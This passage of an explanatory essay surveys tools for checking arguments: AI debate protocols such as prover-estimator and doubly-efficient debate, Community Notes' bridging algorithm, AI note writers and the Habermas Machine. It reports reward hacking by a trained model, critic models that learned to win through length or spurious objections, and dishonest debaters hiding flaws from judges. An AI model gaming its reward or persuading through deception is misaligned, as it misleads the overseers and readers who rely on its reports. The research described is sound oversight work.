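In the same discussion, Barnes thought it quite plausible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments fails for some claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may also have chosen poor tactics, since they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. An experiment could settle this by giving able debaters hours to build a misleading case on a question with a known answer, telling the honest side nothing about where the flaw is, and paying both sides to win. The experiments since 2020 have fallen far short of this, so their positive results should not reassure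 anyone about long arguments, and their negative results don't show that obfuscation is common.

### Training a model and checking one argument

Most research on debate aims to improve the training of AI systems, but a reasoning aid has a different purpose. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes training methods that make honesty a model's best policy from mechanisms that catch a false statement when a model makes one. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly for training, after which the model can answer questions without a debate.

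Training can succeed even if the judge is often wrong, because it repeats the debate over many thousands of questions. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound arguments and 85% of obfuscated ones. A model that earns a point for each acceptance will score slightly higher by arguing soundly, and over that many questions the difference may be enough to shape its behavior. The same judge is nearly useless to the councillor, because its approval should raise their confidence in the congestion analysis only from 50% to about 51%.

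The formal guarantees also allow exceptions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count training as successful if the model answers almost all questions from some collection correctly. A model that met this standard could still be wrong about the congestion charge, and the councillor would have no way of knowing.

A 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind provided the best evidence so far that debate can improve training. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker model that judged its solutions. Without a critic, the model gradually learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge rated highly, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. When the same model also acted as a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

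| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer checker. The difference in peak accuracy is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. On questions without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training in time.

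The critic also learned to deceive. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was sound, because length impressed the judge. Penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but such penalties can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy rise, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. A public tool whose critic was trained on readers' approval could learn to do the same and talk people out of true conclusions, which would lower *t*.

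Developers also control both sides of a training debate. The two debaters are usually the same model, and the rules can let one see the other's work. Irving regards this as essential and summed up the requirement as "B knows what A knows", where A is the advocate and B the opponent. If the opponent can read the advocate's reasoning or context, and the two are similar in ability, he thinks the advocate should not be able to hide a flaw. If the advocate is a much stronger or very different model, he expects arguments that the advocate can navigate but the opponent can't answer.

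A member of the public can't count on this. The lobbyist who commissioned the congestion analysis may have used a better model than the councillor's tool, and is unlikely to share that model's notes. Nobody can cross-examine the finished document, and its author loses nothing when one reader's tool finds a mistake. The tool's opposing AI therefore has to find the flaw in a stranger's argument using only what it knows and can look up.

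The person reading the exchange can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is about a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Its guarantees depend on two rates that have to be supplied for each application: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim survives a round of checking at most about 15% of the time, and further rounds can reduce the risk. But when the false claim is the conclusion of an obfuscated argument and each check examines one step, the first rate is close to 100%.

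A public opponent's usefulness therefore depends on the kind of flaw. If the analysis counted the same revenue twice or misreported a result from another city, the opponent can show the councillor the two entries or the original report, and the lobbyist's stronger model can't remove that evidence. If the error lies somewhere in 60 plausible assumptions about drivers, the opponent may correctly rate the forecast as unreliable but be unable to identify a faulty step. It will then lose under rules that reward only a demonstrated flaw.

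## Tools that ask how probable each step is instead of where the flaw lies

A reviewer who is sure that a forecast is unreliable but can't say which assumption is wrong loses a debate that rewards only a demonstrated flaw. This reviewer can win in prover-estimator debate, a method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed. One AI makes an argument, and a second estimates how likely each step is to be true, without having to find the flaw. The first AI then has to show that an estimate is wrong. The paper's revision of 23 July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

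### How the debate runs

The prover, Alice, is the AI that defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, is the AI that gives probabilities. Suppose Alice claims that the congestion charge will pay for itself. Bob first estimates the probability that this claim is true, and Alice earns a small reward if his estimate favors her answer. Each round after that has five parts.

1. Alice states whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
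2. She splits the claim into a few smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other. For example, he may think that two of them are either both true or both false.
4. The rules compare Bob's new probabilities with his old one. If they don't agree, Alice gains when she named the right direction and pays when she named the wrong one. The amount depends on the size of the gap.
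5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the next round is about that claim.

In the last round, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and Bob's probability is compared with the person's answer. The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob.

In earlier forms of debate, the opponent chose which claim to pursue, but here Alice chooses because she is the one who has to find a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't spot a bug but can see from a program's structure where bugs are likely. He can ask for tests of those parts, and the programmer can satisfy him with tests that cover the program well, even if no single test is conclusive.

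### Why a hidden flaw earns nothing

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a ten-step argument that works only if every step is true. Exactly one step is false, and neither AI knows which. If Bob had to pick the false step, he would be wrong nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, he can report what he knows, that one step is false and each is equally likely to be it. He therefore gives each step a 90% probability of being true and the conclusion a probability of zero, and these numbers are consistent.

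Alice now has to find a mistake in Bob's numbers. Suppose a person can judge each step directly, so one more round settles the dispute. Alice picks a step and says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the step is true and she gains 0.1, the gap between 90% and certainty, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Her average gain is also zero if she says 90% is too high.

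Hiding the flaw more deeply doesn't help Alice. If she splits the step into ten parts, Bob can give each part a 1% chance of being the false one, which makes his probabilities even harder to beat. The same applies to the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors. Bob can spread his doubt over all the ranges Alice names, and she can't beat his probabilities because she can't factor the number either.

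The result changes if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Suppose Bob gives every step a 90% chance of being true, but Alice knows that step 7 is false. She can pick step 7, declare his estimate too high and gain 0.9. She can also pick any other step, declare his estimate too low and gain 0.1 for certain. Either way, she earns a reward while defending a false conclusion. The method therefore works only if Bob knows about as much as Alice.

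Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists for any strategy Alice might use. They start with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice has a way to tell his probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to remove that advantage, and repeat. After a limited number of corrections, she can no longer tell the two apart on average, and the resulting Bob needs only moderately more computing power than she does. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, so developers would have to find a suitable Bob by training.

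Each split also has to contain only a few smaller claims. Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers, and ten claims have 1,024 combinations. The paper's limit on Bob's size grows about eightfold with each claim added to a split.

### What makes an argument stable

The rules must also protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose her argument needs ten steps to be true, and all of them are. Bob can answer as before that one step is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on any step, so an honest argument again looks almost the same as an obfuscated one.

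Bob's errors may become smaller as the debate descends, so the rules multiply the stakes by a fixed factor each round. If the factor is 4 and the debate goes three levels deep, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1. Alice gains overall as long as Bob's errors don't shrink faster than the stakes grow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this condition with a number ρ (rho), which is also the factor by which the stakes grow. Suppose the chance of a wrong answer on each smaller claim is at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong answer on the larger claim is then at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors on the smaller claims coincide. An argument is stable if all its splits are ρ-stable for a reasonably small ρ.

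The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The claim is therefore stable with ρ = 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. If a conclusion needs all 50 of its steps, ρ is 50, and a 2% chance of error per step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, provided exactly one step fails each time.

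The earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a step is true given the answers to other steps. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each step is true considered separately. The dishonest Bob's marginal probabilities are all 90%, only slightly wrong. But if the first nine steps are true, his numbers imply that the tenth is certainly false, so that conditional probability is as wrong as it can be. A limit on conditional errors would therefore exclude his strategy, which a limit on marginal errors includes. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

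### Two guarantees and their price

Completeness, one of the corrected theorem's two parts, applies when Alice can answer every claim that comes up and can split the question in a stable way. If she is honest, she then earns at least a certain minimum on average, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1/256.

Soundness applies to any Alice within the assumed limits, even one whose argument is unstable and obfuscated. Some Bob can always limit her average earnings to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. If she answers 60% of the questions correctly, he can hold her average to little more than 60% of what an honest Alice could earn. Developers can therefore tell from her average earnings whether training has made her honest.

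Both averages are tiny compared with the last round, where Alice can win or lose almost 1, so her score in a single debate is weak evidence about the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove the judge can always tell which side is right.

To stay sound, the rules must reject some true arguments. If Alice can support a true conclusion only with unstable arguments, she loses even though she knows the answer to every step. The rules can't accept these arguments without also accepting false ones of the same form. The chance *f* is therefore low for all arguments, but the chance *t* is high only for stable ones. Alice needs only one stable argument, though, so she can look for another way to support the same conclusion.

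Developers could set ρ higher so that more arguments qualify. The ten-step argument would qualify at ρ = 10, but the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows by a factor of ρ with each level, so the method would then save nothing over examining every branch. Arguments that need every step to be true can qualify only when ρ is high enough to eliminate the savings.

### Independent evidence

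Independent evidence is the best-known way to make an argument stable. The table shows what happens to a conclusion when an estimator lowers the probability of each step from 99% to 90%.

| What the conclusion needs | Each step 99% likely | Each step 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| All of 50 steps, with independent errors | 61% | 0.5% |
| At least three of five steps, with independent errors | 99.999% | 99.1% |
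| At least three of five steps, with errors that coincide in the worst way | 98.3% | 83.3% |

A modest change in Bob's estimates ruins the 50-step argument but hardly affects the one that relies on a majority of five steps. In the last row, whenever errors occur, they affect exactly three of the five steps, the fewest that can overturn a majority.

In a June 2025 post about the method, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence. The proof adapts the mathematician John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts by having the parts vote. The post still used conditional probabilities, but simple arithmetic shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose an argument needs 50 steps, and each step has nine independent lines of evidence, each 90% reliable. A majority of the nine is right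 about 99.9% of the time, so the whole argument is right about 96% of the time. With only one line of evidence per step, the whole argument is right about 0.5% of the time.

The first difficulty is finding enough evidence, since 50 steps with nine lines of evidence each require 450 lines in total. The second is establishing that the lines are independent. Three consultancies' forecasts of how drivers will respond to a congestion charge might all rely on one old study of a single city. If that study is wrong, the three forecasts are no better than one. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent, and leave the question open.

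A tool that traces citations could reveal the shared study. It would be less likely to detect that three economists learned the same modeling habits, or that three AI systems trained on much the same text make the same mistakes. Alice also has a reason to present related evidence as independent, because doing so makes her argument look more stable than it is. Someone therefore has to check whether the evidence is independent, which may be harder than checking the evidence itself.

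### Checking at random, with a right to object

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version that replaces the estimates with random checks. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and marks each one true or false. Bob can object that too few errors would overturn her conclusion, and if he is right, he wins at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

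Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most correct published papers support it, and Alice marks two thirds of the papers as correct and supportive. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those marks are wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by checking one at random. But if she marks only 50 of 99 papers, a single wrong mark would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can then object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and win.

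This method spot-checks arguments and accepts only those on which spot checks work. It can save a lot of work when each claim splits into smaller claims. Three levels of splits, with 99 smaller claims per split, produce about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at each level, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 190 runs raise that to 95%.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand how the smaller claims combine, not which of Alice's answers are wrong, so it matters less whether he knows as much as she does. Alice still has to know the answers, and the judge at the bottom has to be right.

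However, the new rules accept the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules of this kind can do much better. For example, if ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human judgments, even if an honest Bob helps and the checker can see the whole argument. If a conclusion needs all of 50 claims at each of three levels, the minimum is over 110,000.

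The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the checker can ask a person questions but knows nothing else about how the person answers. It also assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different. A checker could do better by using some structure in how people judge, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods, which in effect require reading the judge's program, would carry over to people. The difficulty with unstable arguments therefore doesn't come from one particular set of rules.

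Removing the second AI doesn't avoid the problem either. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes methods in which a single AI prover convinces the person. According to Li and colleagues, these methods work if the result stays the same when a small share of the human judgments are wrong, or if the judgments follow certain algebraic patterns. The first condition is again a form of stability, and it is hard to imagine opinions about traffic following such patterns.

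### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require stability. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to one step, and the judge reads only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. An honest side needs only slightly more computation than working through the argument takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

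Bob can find any flaw because he can check every step himself, and reading the argument takes him about as much work as writing it took Alice. The method can therefore accept fragile arguments. One example in the 2023 paper is a contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost a company millions. The claim that the whole contract is correct is as unstable as an argument can be, because every clause has to be right, but Bob can read every clause and point to the bad one.

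The drawback is that the argument may be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, explains that an AI may solve a problem with a shortcut it learned from an enormous amount of training data. Justifying the shortcut in steps that a person could judge might take an argument as long as the training data. For the congestion charge, a model may predict well how drivers respond to prices but be unable to write down everything that supports the prediction.

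One could try to shorten the explanation by expanding only the disputed steps. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps, but if Bob knows which step is wrong, Alice has to write only about 2,000. If neither side knows which step is wrong, Bob may have to ask her to expand all of them, which brings the total back to about a million.

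The councillor can therefore choose between two imperfect methods. Doubly-efficient debate works for fragile arguments if someone can write them out in full, while prover-estimator debate allows shortcuts if the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that debaters prove mathematical claims in a language that a computer can check and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. They hope that the two kinds of claims can be separated. A forecast that chains together 200 uncertain assumptions would still fit neither method.

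### The original examples are still unsolved

Barnes, who had described the problem in 2020, admired the mathematics but thought the result should not greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In her comments on the 2025 post, she wrote that the method does not solve the original examples, because the honest physics arguments depended on many steps and the rules would reject them along with the obfuscated ones. She had always seen this as a problem of completeness, since one can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also found it a bit misleading that the paper's title refers to avoiding obfuscation.

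Irving agreed. The post had already stated that the result does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The 2026 revision keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem under certain assumptions. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, saw more progress. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should find it significant that these arguments threaten only completeness.

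Barnes is right about her examples, but the method does more than ignore suspicious arguments. It accepts a well-defined class of true arguments without anyone having to recognize an obfuscated one by its appearance. Its value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined how a developer might argue that an AI trained by debate is safe in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They left the space for evidence of stability blank because they did not yet know how to support that claim.

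To start measuring this, Pfau suggested having two debaters read a textbook proof and argue about whether the proof uses a certain theorem, before a judge who can't see it. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to explain why the real proof is more natural. Such an explanation would resemble expert advice on which approach to a problem is likely to work. Pfau admitted that it is unclear what would count as independent evidence on such a question.

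To solve the original examples, a method would have to accept an unstable argument when the debaters could quickly have found any flaw in it. According to Barnes, the proof that a primality test works meets this condition and the search for a factor of RSA-2048 does not, because mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly see whether a step of the proof is right.

### Planted solutions

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test for this difference. Suppose Alice claims that she can tell whether a range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Bob multiplies two large primes of his own to make a similar number, then asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate about a range that contains one of those primes. If the copy answers that the range contains no factor, Bob can prove it wrong, which shows that Alice's claim is false.

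The test works only if Bob can create a problem of the right kind together with its solution, and Alice can't tell it from the problems that come up in the debate. The first condition can fail even for a simple puzzle. A hash function is a program that scrambles any input into a short, unpredictable code. If a puzzle asks for an input with a given code, Bob can choose an input first and use its code as the puzzle. But if the puzzle supplies a random text and asks for an addition that gives the combined text one fixed code, making the puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving it.

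A reader objected that the copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if the planted problem was about as hard as the original, and that the researchers didn't know how to define this kind of similarity usefully. They therefore could not make the method work.

The idea may still be useful for public tools. Suppose an AI reports that it checked all 200 steps of the congestion analysis and found nothing wrong. The councillor's tool could plant errors in copies of similar forecasts and count how many the AI finds. If the AI finds 90% of them, its report becomes better evidence that the analysis is sound. But people will mostly plant the kinds of errors they already know how to find. An AI could catch every sum that counts the same revenue twice and still miss a plausible but false assumption about drivers.

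### Arguments from strangers

All these methods are harder to use on a stranger's document than in training. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, Bob is built from Alice and can use her abilities at every step of his calculation. The councillor's tool has no access to the lobbyist's model, which may be stronger. The lobbyist may also have seen unpublished results from a trial of the charge, and so know which step is false while the tool still gives that step a 90% chance of being true.

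The tool could run both sides itself, with one copy of its model defending the analysis and another estimating how probable each step is. Both copies would have the same knowledge, but the lobbyist would still have chosen the argument. The lobbyist could use a stronger model to consider 1,000 possible assumptions and pick the 200 that the tool's model is most likely to overrate, and neither copy would detect this. Running both sides would also make the tool reject some true conclusions, because the defending copy may lack information that the author had.

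Both prover-estimator debate and the random checks of Li and colleagues also need Alice to keep splitting her claims until a person can judge them. A finished document can't do this. The publisher of an important analysis could provide such a prover, for example by making the AI that helped write it available for questions. The councillor would then at least have a prover that can explain why each assumption is there.

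The estimator also has to adapt to the prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the prover. A public tool would instead check a different author's argument each time. Buhl and colleagues describe an expensive alternative for research papers written by an AI. The developer would train a checker on questions about one paper, then run the debate several times and use the paper only if it passed every time. This might be worthwhile for an analysis that will decide national policy, but probably not for one city's congestion charge.

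Human judges can also share a bias. A reader of the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner, imagined judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable and positive-sounding ones probable. Since Alice writes the smaller claims, she can word them to exploit this. Bob must then either contradict the judges or copy their bias and become inconsistent, and he loses either way. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem. Even a judge who checked every branch of the argument would reach the wrong answer, so rules that only speed up this process can't be expected to fix it. He thought other rules might withstand some kinds of bias, and Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased.

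Buhl and colleagues worry less about random mistakes, which should cancel out over many training debates. This averaging doesn't help a tool that gives one verdict on one question.

Prover-estimator debate also doesn't catch a word whose meaning changes between steps. "Revenue" might mean money collected in one branch of an argument and money left after costs in another. A judge who sees only the end of one branch has no reason to notice the change. Barnes and Christiano's form of cross-examination was meant to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues hope that future rules will combine cross-examination of this kind with probability estimates.

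The research on prover-estimator debate is still theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and Irving expect that the exact rules may be too restrictive for practical training. But the paper suggests a method a public tool could try now, in which two models estimate how likely each step of an argument is to be true and the tool compares their answers. If the councillor's tool gave each of 60 assumptions about drivers a 95% chance of being right, and the conclusion needed all of them, it could report only about a 5% chance that all 60 are right, assuming their errors are independent. It would give the same figure to a correct forecast that depended on 60 such assumptions, and the forecaster would have to find independent evidence for them or a conclusion that needs fewer of them.

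## Tools that rely on agreement among readers or on track records

Some tools rate a claim by whether people who usually disagree both accept it, or by how often its source was right in the past, without examining the argument itself. A hidden flaw in the argument can't prevent such a rating, but the rating favors truth only where agreement or past accuracy correlates with truth.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

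On the social network X, volunteers write short notes about posts that may mislead and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note appeared publicly if at least 84% of its ratings were favorable. One political camp could reach that threshold alone if few of its opponents took part. In February 2022 the platform, then called Twitter, switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it predicts the rating that a rater *u* will give a note *n*:

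predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

- *μ* is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the leniency of this rater.
- *i*<sub>n</sub> is the helpfulness of this note beyond what viewpoints and leniency explain.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction when both have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.

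A rating of helpful counts as 1 and not helpful as 0. The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without any information about the raters' politics. It penalizes large values of *i*<sub>n</sub> five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes as much as it can to viewpoint first. The note's status depends only on *i*<sub>n</sub>. In the 2022 version, a note appears if *i*<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40, counts as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower, and otherwise "needs more ratings".

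Suppose that 95 raters have viewpoint +1 and five have viewpoint −1, that *μ* is 0.2, and that all raters are equally lenient. If we ignore the penalties, the formula treats two notes as follows.

| | Favorable in the large camp | Favorable in the small camp | Favorable overall | *f*<sub>n</sub> | *i*<sub>n</sub> | Appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 86% | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
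| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The old rule would have shown the first note and held back the second. The current system adds models and filters, but they still represent each viewpoint with a single number.

### When agreement follows truth

Requiring agreement across camps removes errors that only one camp makes. Suppose each camp accepts 80% of accurate notes, 50% of inaccurate notes that suit its own politics and 10% of inaccurate notes that suit the other camp's. If the camps judge independently, both accept 64% of the accurate notes but only 5% of these inaccurate ones. Other inaccurate notes suit neither camp and mislead both for the same reason. If both camps accept the same half of these, requiring agreement removes none of the errors.

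Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users about posts that contributors had already flagged as potentially misleading. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the old rule. In a later survey the new method's effect was 26%. These figures measure persuasion, so a convincing but mistaken note would have scored as well as a correct one.

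In 2024, Allen and colleagues tested accuracy more directly by examining notes about COVID-19 vaccines, and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Evidence that bridging itself improved quality is weaker. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), ten evaluators judged 160 notes, half from before the 2022 change and half from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The contributors' ratings did become less partisan, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%.

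Most proposed Community Notes never appear publicly. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), raters reached a consensus, favorable or unfavorable, on 11.5% of notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got one rated helpful.

These figures suggest that the tool is fairly sound but very incomplete. If 80% of proposed notes are accurate, 10% of proposed notes appear, and 97% of those that appear are accurate, then an accurate note has about a 12% chance of appearing (*t*) and an inaccurate one has a 1.5% chance (*f*). This is only a rough illustration, because the 97% comes from a single topic, but it shows why a reader can learn something from a note that appears and almost nothing from the absence of one.

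Notes are also slow. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its note, whereas a post gets half its reposts within about six hours.

### AI note writers

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed to remedy the shortage of notes by letting AI systems write them alongside people, while leaving all the rating to people. X admitted the first AI writers that September. A year later, 86% more notes were reaching readers each day, according to the team that runs the system, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

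The team's own AI, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those displayed. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Of the posts with a note on display, 30% were ones where only people had proposed notes, and 42% were ones where only AI had.

Every stage of the Community Writer selects for raters' approval. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the writer skips most of the others. A second model, which the team trained on past notes, drafts the text, and a third predicts how raters will receive it. After publication, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This selection saves volunteers' time, and the Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings. But it also rewards the AI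 for avoiding posts on which the camps disagree, including those where one camp is simply wrong.

Independent researchers ran an AI writer on X for three months. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. 13% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human notes, but the AI usually could not write a note until users had flagged the post, so its notes came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a small but statistically significant advantage.

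The AI did best on health, medicine and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Raters were more likely to call its notes unnecessary than human ones, often because it had corrected a joke. In ratings that were less than fully favorable, raters marked AI notes as incorrect 24% of the time and human notes 23% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. AI notes therefore seem to be about as acceptable as human ones, or slightly more so. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from ratings how often both camps accepted the same mistake.

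Forethought would go further with "community notes for everything", short cards that add context to questionable claims anywhere on the internet. It estimates that a note on a post-length text would cost between one and ten cents. AI classifiers would predict which cards readers across the spectrum will find helpful, so a card could appear before anyone had rated it. Readers' later reactions would correct the classifiers. Before those reactions come in, the tool would rely on predicted agreement, which is a less direct sign of truth than actual agreement.

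### Topics on which agreement fails

Agreement is hardest to reach on politics. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that accurate notes are less likely to earn helpful status on more polarizing subjects, such as national elections. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes on political posts tend to be less helpful and more polarized, and that the opposite is true of notes on more clearly misleading posts.

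Citing good sources doesn't always help a note. In *Request a Note*, notes that cited high-quality websites tended to be more polarized. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined notes that appeared and later disappeared. It found that raters whose views differed from the author's were harsher on notes with high-quality sources, which made those notes look less helpful than they otherwise would have.

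A possible explanation is that people disagree about institutions as well as politics. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The first number matched the left-right political divide. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second number and 11.7% of those with the most.

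Two people may vote the same way but differ in whether they trust the health authorities. If both find a note helpful, they agree despite a real difference, but a model with only one dimension, political leaning, doesn't capture that. Andreou and Sirivianos don't claim that X should have published all the missing notes, since some may have been less helpful. A second dimension could also make the rule stricter if designers required agreement on both.

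Because a note needs support from both camps to be published, either camp can block it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use. The note reached helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

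### When nobody can refute the argument

None of these studies included an obfuscated argument, but the rating rule suggests how one would fare. Suppose someone posts that the congestion charge will never cover its costs, and a note cites a detailed analysis forecasting that it will pay for itself in six years. The note is short, neutral in tone and links to the full 200 steps. Raters from both camps can confirm that the analysis exists and contains that figure. If they can't find anything wrong with it, many will rate the note as helpful, and it may appear even though the forecast is false. Bridging doesn't protect against this error because both camps make it for the same reason.

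The argument can also keep a true note from appearing. If the post shares the analysis itself, a critic might write a note saying that the forecast depends on 60 uncertain assumptions and is probably wrong, but be unable to name a false assumption. Raters already mark down many notes as opinion or speculation, and they could easily object to this one on the same grounds. That gives supporters of the charge a respectable reason to reject the note, which can't appear without their approval.

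An advocate can probably block a true note more easily than get a false one published, because blocking only requires giving one camp enough reason to doubt the note, while publishing requires persuading both. Bridging is therefore likely to be better at keeping out false notes than at publishing true ones on such questions. Readers will still be misled if they take the absence of a note as a sign that the original post was correct.

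### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes selects statements that opposing camps accept, while the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes such statements and works with small groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a social or political question.
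2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The language model revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The successful statements followed the majority but also included points from dissenters. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

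The Habermas Machine is designed to find common ground, not truth. All the measures just listed concern what people prefer or whether they converge, and a group can converge on an error. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the machine can't check facts. Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, raised concerns in *The Guardian* that a minority may be too small to affect the group's statement even if the decision affects it most, and that people who never explain their feelings to each other may not develop empathy for the other side.

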